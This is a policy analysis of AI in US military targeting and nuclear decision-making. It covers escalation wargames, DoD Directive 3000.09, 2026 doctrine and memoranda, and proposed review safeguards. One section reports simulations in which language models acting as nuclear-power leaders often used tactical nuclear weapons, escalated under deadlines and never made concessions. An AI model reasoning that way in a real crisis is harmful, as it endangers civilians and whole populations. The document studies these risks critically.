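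In the first round, the groups' choices did not differ significantly. Players in both groups combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other measures, and those who didn't know the rival's capabilities made more diplomatic approaches to learn about them. CSIS regards this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The result is much narrower than that. With about 15 people in each group, the games were likely to detect only a very large difference, such as 25% of one group and 75% of the other choosing a military response. More importantly, CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how fast they had to decide. The players had time to talk, which shorter decision times would take away.

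### Simulated crises with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. Payne scored the actions on an escalation ladder where tactical nuclear use began at 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

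Twelve games had a stated deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, and its median peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175 to 900. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of its games with a deadline. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline.

Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns before a losing position became final, but they did not give the models less time to think. The games are therefore relevant to Horowitz's concern about leaders who expect imminent defeat, but they don't show whether a staff with five minutes instead of fifty is more likely to escalate. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

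Two other results are more relevant to misread signals. First, Payne had the program occasionally replace a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected player was told. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the ladder. Second, no model made a concession. Eight concessions were available, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but the mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, in 6.9% of moves.

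*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose nuclear options much less often. It gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of the escalation answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

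The two measures are not directly comparable. Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 independent turns would use them in roughly a quarter of games. That is still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found for tactical use, so playing against an opponent, or the wording of his scenarios, probably made a difference too.

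Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the answers, and all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This is their most useful figure for a headquarters that wants quick advice, because an officer who asks once and acts immediately may follow a recommendation that the same model would not have given a minute later. Asking five times would take little time and would reveal the disagreement, but someone would then have to decide what to do about it.

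Neither study shows how governments would behave. Newer models have surpassed those tested, and no government has proposed letting a language model command its nuclear forces. The most useful test of the argument about mutual acceleration would be an experiment in which two teams of experienced people, with the same software, face each other under shorter and longer time limits, but no one has run one yet.

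### Nuclear command and the human in the loop

The department's 2022 summary proposes extending JADC2 to nuclear command and control "where appropriate", which could make a crisis safer. If a president's orders can travel by more routes, an enemy is less likely to cut every route, and the president has less reason to launch early. But if conventional forces also depend on the nuclear system's satellites and radars, an enemy that attacks those sensors to blind an American air campaign will also damage the warning of a nuclear attack. Horowitz notes that such shared systems could put nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional war. CSIS warns American planners that their own strikes on a rival's networks could set off an automated nuclear response.

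Under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, American policy requires a human in the loop for every step that is critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have made some such commitment; the exceptions are North Korea and Israel. The American commitment therefore appears to stand, but a later administration can replace the policy in a posture review, and the agreement with Xi gives neither country a way to inspect the other's software.

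The word "informing" makes the American pledge broader than a promise that a person will launch the weapons. The pledge should also cover the officer who decides whether a warning is real. It does not stop AI from sorting the sensor data or drafting the options the officer sees, so the limits of human review described earlier also apply.

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and reported it as one. A rule that requires a human in the loop would put an officer in Petrov's position, but it could not guarantee that the officer would be as sceptical or have time to question the warning.

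### Whether better information buys time

The best reply to these fears is O'Shaughnessy's argument that faster sensing leaves more time for thought. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, so recognising the launch even a few minutes sooner would help. Faster analysis might also expose a false alarm. Horowitz therefore warns against trusting good software too little as well as too much. CSIS argues more broadly that uncertainty about capabilities and resolve makes restraint harder, so algorithms that reduce that uncertainty should support deterrence.

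Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) answer in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that people would have to spend the saved minutes checking the software. Software that read the sensors once a minute and raised a false alarm once in a million readings would still report a nonexistent attack about every two years. If the software saved four minutes but the staff needed six to verify its warning, the president would have two minutes less to decide than without it.

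Their objection is strongest if the software replaces an existing system. Staff already have to check warnings from radars and satellites, and an extra alert that arrives four minutes early lets them start checking sooner. As long as nobody acts on that alert alone, the president loses nothing. But the adversary could eliminate the four-minute gain by moving its missiles closer.

Information can also make a crisis worse, depending on what it reveals. A leader with reliable evidence that the other side has not launched has a reason to wait. But reliable evidence of where all the other side's launchers are, available for the next ten minutes, gives the leader a reason to strike first and the other side a reason to fire before that happens.

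## What US policy requires of human judgment

American policy requires a human in the loop for nuclear decisions but has no such general rule for conventional weapons. The main rule for conventional weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can satisfy this requirement by approving a target in a few seconds, and the directive largely does not cover the software that put the target on the screen. In 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine and the president ordered an update of the directive. The new doctrine is not public, and no updated directive seems to have been made public.

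### What "appropriate" leaves open

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the directive, defines "fielding" and "operating state" but not "human judgment" or "appropriate". The word "loop" does not appear in the directive. The plural in "appropriate levels of human judgment" suggests that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A Patriot crew judges when to switch on automatic fire against missiles, and the commander of a bomber crew judges whether to hit a particular building. Both can count as human judgment over the use of force, although nobody approves each shot the Patriot fires automatically.

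The requirement is also mainly about design. A weapon must *allow* people to exercise judgment, which it can do even if a tired operator exercises none. The department does require anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. But the policy sets no minimum time for a decision and does not list what an operator must know before making one.

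Other clauses are more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. Operators need clear feedback on what the system is doing and a clear way to turn its functions on and off. Testers must show that the weapon works against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. These clauses substantially limit a weapon that runs without supervision, because they require someone to decide beforehand where and for how long it may operate.

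A stricter rule requiring a person to approve every shot would make some defences useless against a salvo of missiles. The flexible wording avoids that problem, but it gives outsiders no way to tell when the level of human judgment has become too low.

### Which weapons need senior approval

How much review a weapon needs depends mostly on who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a certain model. A drone that an officer sends to attack any tank of that model in a valley is therefore autonomous, because the officer has not selected its targets.

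| System | What the person decides | Senior approval under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb aimed at a building | Which building to hit | Not required (semi-autonomous) |
| Ship's defences that fire on incoming missiles while the crew can stop them | When to switch them on | Not required (exception for defence) |
| Drone that searches a valley for tanks | Where it searches, and for what | Required before development and again before fielding |
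| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Which suggestions to approve | Directive does not apply, on the usual reading |

The exception for defence covers supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle one by one. It applies only when the system attacks equipment, not people. The department has therefore sensibly relaxed its strictest procedure where there is least time to act and the target is easiest to recognise. Supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are some non-lethal weapons.

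Three senior officials must approve each of the remaining autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires new approval.

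The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it turned a vague process into a usable procedure without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. It also urged the department to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant for urgent military need.

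Outsiders know very little about how strict the reviews are. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The rule may have discouraged risky proposals in its first decade, or its exceptions may have covered everything the services wanted. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on any particular weapon's review.

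### A ranked list approved in seconds

Suppose a headquarters uses software that combines satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports, and ranks 200 buildings to strike. An officer spends six seconds on each and approves all 200 in 20 minutes. Aircraft then drop guided bombs on the buildings' coordinates.

The department excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from the directive, so it doesn't cover the ranking software, which fires nothing. It does cover the bombs, but they need no senior approval because a person chose each building, which makes them semi-autonomous. Their design left room for human judgment, since the officer could have rejected any of the 200 buildings. On the usual reading, the headquarters has complied with the directive.

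The software arguably chose the buildings, since the department defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". But the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention and prioritize those selected, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. It doesn't include a test of whether the operator had enough time or information to refuse. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this problem before the congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

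The drone needs two rounds of senior approval, even though an officer might spend an hour studying the valley, the roads and the likely civilian traffic before releasing it. Oddly, the officer with six seconds per building needs none. The drone gets more review because an ambulance may arrive after the officer has studied the area, and nobody will be there to recognise it. Still, the amount of review depends on what the machine does after the last human decision, and hardly at all on how good that decision was.

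Decision-support software is still subject to the five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020, which apply to its AI generally. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the department to test its systems within defined uses and make their methods open to audit. But they don't require a panel of senior officials to approve the software, and, like the directive, they don't define "appropriate". The directive's requirement to test against an adversary who adapts would also be useful for decision-support software.

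CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would close part of the gap, because targeting software would then have to meet the directive's standards for testing and clear displays. But as long as a person approved each target, the chain would presumably count as semi-autonomous and still not need senior approval. The department would also have to change the definition of operator control, for instance by requiring that the operator can see the evidence and has time to examine it.

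Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, she imagines a naval intelligence officer whose screen identifies an attack craft with 94% confidence. The officer has time to read the number but not to ask whether the intercepted signal really came from that boat. The delay would not apply to defences against munitions already in flight, and commanders could waive it when necessary.

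Viteznik draws her five-second minimum largely from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a minimal understanding of what is happening, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. This is reasonable evidence that a one-second decision is worthless, but a driver can look at the road, while an officer may have only a score and a box on a map. Five seconds would also do little for deliberate targeting. At that rate, one person could approve all of the more than 13,000 targets struck in Operation Epic Fury in about 18 hours. Viteznik calls the delay a floor and expects commanders to require more time where civilians are present, but the officer with 200 buildings already takes longer than the minimum.

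### What the law of war asks

The law of war applies whether or not software counts as a weapon. Attackers must direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. They must also take precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. It also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

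The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the US wording on human judgment as one of three versions that Australia's coalition partners use on the same legal basis. So the choice of wording doesn't change the legal duties.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Unlike sensor-to-shooter time, this standard adjusts to the time available. Planners preparing to bomb a fixed compound next week can be expected to search business listings, but a crew with a missile forty seconds away can't. If a program can compare a target with public maps in a second, a commander will have trouble explaining why nobody ran it. AI could therefore raise the legal standard of care as well as help people meet it.

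The six-second approval isn't necessarily unlawful either. The duty to verify covers planners as well as the officer who approves the strike, and that officer may rely on analysts who spent days on each building. Six seconds may then be enough to confirm that nothing has changed. The danger is that everyone assumes someone else has verified the target when nobody has, as Central Command's staff seem to have done before the Minab strike.

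Law also works mostly after the event, and investigators need records to apply it. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that policymakers should worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether anyone can audit its decisions. He warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how complex statistical software reached a particular recommendation. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's capacity to study civilian harm has shrunk. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had lost or reassigned staff who did this work and stopped funding a platform for the data, and that a senior steering committee had not kept meeting.

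### The January strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. According to Military Times, the department will redesign its workflows and operational concepts around what AI can currently do. The directive is of little help in judging such a change, because a new workflow can determine when an officer first sees a target, and how many other targets are in the queue, without altering any weapon.

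According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an order of 9 January also required vendors to accept that the department may put their models to "any lawful use", and implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its models from use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, and it and the department fell out in February and March.

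The dispute gives some evidence of how officials read the directive. If they thought it always required a person to approve an attack, the first of Anthropic's conditions would have barely constrained them. Their resistance fits the text, which permits fully autonomous weapons after review. But they may also have objected to any supplier setting limits on military operations, so the dispute doesn't show that they planned to field such weapons soon. Part of the trouble was that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the department's definitions.

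### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The military approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the revision only from Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed it and described it in a June article that NDTV republished.

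A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as a human in the loop, with a person initiating each action. It foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The expected benefits include a shorter sensor-to-shooter cycle and a higher tempo.

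The size of this change depends on what "actions" means. If AI starts an attack while a person watches, the weapon is an operator-supervised autonomous system under Directive 3000.09 and needs senior approval twice unless an exception applies. If AI only sends a drone to take a second look at a building, no weapon is involved and the directive doesn't apply. Bloomberg's quotations don't show which the drafters meant. Either way, the directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to publish doctrine consistent with it, so a forecast in a doctrine chapter can't replace that senior review.

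The doctrine also warns that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. Forces must take care not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use, and the revision has new material on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multi-year process, so the war with Iran may have had little influence on them.

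A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This statement is stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons, and is hard to reconcile with a doctrine in which AI is expected to initiate actions. It may well be accurate about current practice, but the department can change that practice without breaking any published rule. The official also didn't define which decisions are critical.

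### The June memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The department must then review the directive every year.

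The privacy advocacy group EPIC criticizes the memorandum in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) wrote more cautiously that the memorandum could herald a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The text supports the cautious reading. The memorandum doesn't delete the clause on human judgment, and it directs agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But it never uses the phrase "human judgment", and the update has to be consistent with the memorandum's four aims of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which a person on the loop can do without approving anything in advance.

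The memorandum might also affect decision-support software through a separate policy it orders, due on the same date, for AI in national security systems. That legal category includes systems used to command military forces, so it would seem to cover Maven. The policy could set rules for displays, testing or review times that the directive has never applied to such software. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which the public could not check.

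The department does not seem to have publicly announced a new Directive 3000.09 by early December 2026. Thirteen days after the deadline, Military Times still described the 2023 version as the department's policy. The department may have missed the deadline, or issued an update without publishing it, as the military did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to what the department requires, though it predates the strategy and doctrine that officers are now supposed to follow.

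### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has mostly asked for information. Section 1061 of the enacted defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 covers notification when the department waives the directive's requirements. As summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, it also adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law about approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. The section addresses part of Human Rights Watch's complaint about waivers, but not decision-support software, which needs no waiver because the directive doesn't require approval for it.

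The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 could go further. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision would put into law what is now only department policy, which a secretary can rewrite. Whether it would change targeting depends on the details, because the officer with 200 buildings already has full authority over, and responsibility for, each strike. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

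Negotiators were still working on that bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. If the present Congress doesn't finish the bill by then, it expires and the next Congress must start again.

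On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to field autonomous weapons faster, and a Pentagon memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date it would begin operating. According to the memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation he wants. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that a Senate proposal for a similar command would also give it authority over operational testing. Under the current directive, the Pentagon's independent test office judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards. A command under orders to field weapons quickly would have less incentive to fail them, so Congress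 would need to make clear that the independent office keeps that job.

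## How officials reconcile speed with human judgment

American policy doesn't define an "appropriate" level of human judgment, but officials regularly claim that faster targeting preserves it. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI programs that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, described it as "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". According to the announcement, Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

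On the same day, Bloomberg revealed the unpublished doctrine, which allows AI to start actions while people monitor it. In the article, republished by NDTV, a Pentagon official responded by describing all of the department's AI in nearly the same words the announcement had used for Agent Network. The official may have been reusing a standard line without checking that it applied to each system. For example, a Patriot battery in automatic mode fits Stanley's phrase "every targeting decision" only if switching the battery on counts as the decision.

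Officials' statements since 2022 add up to roughly this position: software collects and ranks information, and a person approves each strike or, where there is no time for that, people set the rules beforehand. In either case, people answer for the result. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, made the last point in December 2023, saying that laws are enforced against people, not machines (Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023)). Officials defend this position with four arguments, each of which needs different evidence.

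### Machines prepare and people decide

Most official statements rely on this argument. Admiral Cooper told a Pentagon briefing during a pause in the war with Iran that "humans are always in the loop" (New Kerala, 2026). Vice President J.D. Vance told Air Force Academy graduates much the same, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it.

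The argument works only if the preparation shows the officer the serious alternatives, including not striking, and provides enough evidence to reject the software's recommendation. Software on the "support" side of Deptula's line can still largely determine the outcome by choosing which targets the officer sees. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems have escaped scrutiny because of a flawed presumption that they preserve the human role. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau writes in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* that reviewers may increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it.

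Officials can fairly answer that a commander who receives options in seconds can take longer to choose among them. They could also test whether the software offered the right options by having analysts examine a random sample of what it discarded. If the analysts look at 300 discarded items and find nothing that a commander should have seen, they can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious omissions is below 1%, which could still mean up to 100 among 10,000 discarded items. At a minute per item, the audit would take one analyst five hours and wouldn't delay any strike.

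### Faster processing leaves people more time to think

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that before Maven, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Software that processes the video should give analysts more time to think.

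But Stanley's figures suggest that much of the time saved goes to handling more targets. At a conference in August he said that Army doctrine still teaches that a corps targeting cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day, whereas American forces in the Iran campaign handled more than 1,000 (GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO*). The higher figure seems to describe only the opening day, since the campaign's 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 340 a day. That average is still about 25 times the doctrinal figure, so the staff would need about 25 times as many working hours to give each target the same attention as before. The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because a corps cell is one headquarters, while the Iran campaign drew on a whole theatre's staff and a target list compiled over decades.

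Stanley told the conference that intelligence staffs couldn't update 1,000 targets a day by hand, and that "automation is the only way forward". He was arguing that there was too much work for the available staff, which is a good reason to automate but doesn't guarantee them more time to think. Feldstein told O'Connor that commands use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

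In his May statement, Stanley credited the software with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He gave no figure for how long anyone examined a target, though Central Command may already have records that would provide one. Since strikes were much less frequent after the first day, the same staff could have spent roughly three times as long on each target. If review times rose by a similar amount, particularly for difficult targets, the time saved went to human judgment. If they didn't, the command would need to show that the first day's reviews were already thorough, for instance by having a separate team repeat some of them.

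### Rules set in advance are human judgment too

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in March 2026 that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk (SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in general terms that delegating authority beforehand protects deliberation, since people have more time to debate rules when they are not under fire.

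This works as long as the actual case resembles the ones they had in mind. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, gave Task & Purpose the example of a landmine. An officer may choose the minefield with great care, but the mine can't distinguish friend from foe and is hard to recall. At the school in Minab, the mismatch developed more slowly. People once had good reason to classify the site as military, but the classification remained after the facts changed.

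Michael described the difficulty of writing rules in advance, although he was talking about contracts. He said Anthropic offered the department an exception for defence against hypersonic missiles and then another for drone swarms. He replied that exceptions wouldn't work, because he couldn't predict everything the department might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Rules for a battle need to last only days or hours, which makes prediction much easier, as long as somebody ensures that they expire.

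To show that its advance judgments are sound, a command could write down the assumptions behind each one, such as that no civilian aircraft will be in the area before noon, and have staff check after every engagement whether they were true. In exercises, the organisers could make one of the assumptions false without warning, perhaps by sending a medical flight through the area, and see whether the system or its crew held fire.

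The RUSI commentary contrasts this kind of preparation with Operation Epic Fury, in which it claims AI compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point", a stronger claim than the public evidence supports.

### Waiting for a person can cost lives or lose the war

Kendall stated this argument most bluntly in 2023, when he said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose" (U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*). He accepted that people could supervise the AI but thought a side that tried to intervene would lose. In Michael's example, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. AI would judge whether an object was a warhead or a decoy and choose which weapon to fire at it, according to Pirate Wires. Sam Tangredi of the Naval War College extends the argument to unmanned naval systems. He expects they will need to make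 lethal decisions in wartime without direct human input (Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*).

Kendall's statement can't be true in general if Cooper's is official practice, because a force that keeps a human in the loop for every strike would, on Kendall's view, have chosen to lose. The two statements are compatible if they apply to different decisions, but officials seldom specify which. Michael's cases are persuasive, but they are narrow and give little reason to speed up the bombing of a building. One is a missile intercept, which he calls low-risk because it happens in space, and the other is a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep.

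The machine also has to be good at the task, however short the deadline. Kendall, now out of office, added this condition in July 2026. If AI becomes better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said, "let the AI do it", but only if one can be confident that it is better (Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026)). Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, likewise wants confidence that AI will deliver violence only where people intend it (Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026)).

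As of 2024, US military tests reported by Tech Brew found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. Software has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the present system. But Kendall's condition requires a current comparison, and experts cited by the Royal Australian Air Force think the Pentagon lacks the workforce and testing facilities to verify such systems independently.

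The comparison is fairly easy to design for missile defence. Testers would replay recorded engagements, including false alarms, under the real deadline. They would compare software alone, a crew alone, and software with a crew that can veto it, counting the missiles that got through and the friendly aircraft hit. If the veto made results worse, Kendall would be right about that weapon.

### Sorting decisions by the time they can bear

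The obvious way to reconcile the four arguments is to apply them to different decisions. Talbert wants only "the right parts" of the kill chain to stay slow. A staff could sort decisions by how late they can be made and still work, and by how much irreversible harm a mistake would do.

The armed forces already do some of this sorting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe deliberate targeting, which handles targets known well in advance, and dynamic targeting, which handles unexpected ones with the few aircraft held on alert. This shows that sorting is feasible, though no published trial compares commands that sort carefully with those that don't. Sorting barely slows a command if the staff do it before the fighting.

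The main weakness of exempting urgent targets from review is that it gives officers a reason to call a target urgent. The command should therefore require whoever marks a target as urgent to record what would be lost by waiting, and check a sample of those reasons later. Under General Franks in 2003, one of the CSET authors repeatedly saw targets on lists compiled months earlier suddenly become priorities, but a target that becomes a priority isn't always about to move.

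### A missile and a building

Here is how one such scheme might treat Michael's missile and a building on a pre-planned target list:

| | Missile, 90 seconds from impact | Building on a target list |
|---|---|---|
| What people settle beforehand | Where, when and at what kind of track the system may fire | What evidence makes a building a valid target |
| What the screen shows | Missile, decoy or aircraft, and whether a second sensor agrees | Possible uses, the evidence for each, and the date of the newest image |
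| What a person does at the time | Watches, and can stop later launches | Examines the evidence, then approves, delays or refuses |
| Minimum review | None | A fixed set of checks |
| What staff check afterwards | Whether the track was what the system took it for | What the building was, as well as the damage |

Suppose the sensors need 20 seconds to establish the missile's track and the interceptor must launch by the fiftieth second, which leaves the crew 30 seconds. If they need 40 seconds to stop the system, they can't prevent a mistaken first launch. The command should then admit that the judgment about this launch was made earlier, when an officer switched the system on, and should not describe the launch as supervised. Requiring confirmation from a second sensor might take five of the 30 seconds, which is probably worthwhile when friendly aircraft are nearby but not when only missiles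 are in the air.

The building allows far more time. In the standard air tasking cycle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, staffs develop and prioritise targets between 60 and 36 hours before the flying day begins, and finish the detailed orders 12 hours before it. A cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. Suppose there are 300, and each gets 45 minutes of human work:

- 20 minutes for an analyst to study recent images
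- 12 minutes to consider what else the building might be
- 12 minutes for a second person to check the result
- 1 minute for the approving officer to write down why it is a valid target

That comes to 225 hours. Nineteen people working 12 hours each could finish the work within the 24 hours set aside for developing targets, without delaying any aircraft.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see an opportunity to shorten the 72-hour cycle, which has long frustrated senior commanders. If software cut the whole cycle to 24 hours and every stage shrank in proportion, the staff would have eight hours to develop targets. Keeping the review at 45 minutes per building would then take about 28 people. With only 19, each building would get 30 minutes. The command could therefore speed up the cycle without reducing the review, but it would need about nine more people.

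### What the safeguards cost

Talbert wants doctrine to require software to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even when this takes longer. For the building, the software might put "school" beside "barracks" and list the evidence for each. The software generates the list in seconds, so most of the 12 minutes in the example goes to reading it. The case for this rule rests mainly on Talbert's reasoning and the training exercise in which his team's software overlooked a man in disguise. But one intelligence agency has accepted a similar tradeoff. On the same panel as Stanley in August, Major General Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that analysts must be able to explain where a model's information came from and how it reached its answer. According to GovCIO Media & Research, he said this problem had "held us back" from certain capabilities.

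Talbert also suggests hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, because people tend to anchor on a number. This takes a few seconds per target. The analyst still sees the recommendation first, so the software can influence the judgment. Hiding the recommendation too would be safer in that respect, but the West Point cadets, who answered before seeing any advice, also rejected much of the correct advice.

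Having one person find a target and another authorise the strike is already common American practice. This requires more staff, and Talbert accepts that in small units one person may have to do both tasks with a short break between them. He also wants the approving officer to state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. Writing 300 of these sentences at a minute each would take the officer five hours. No experiment shows that writing the sentence catches errors, and it would be worthless if a language model drafted it for the officer to sign.

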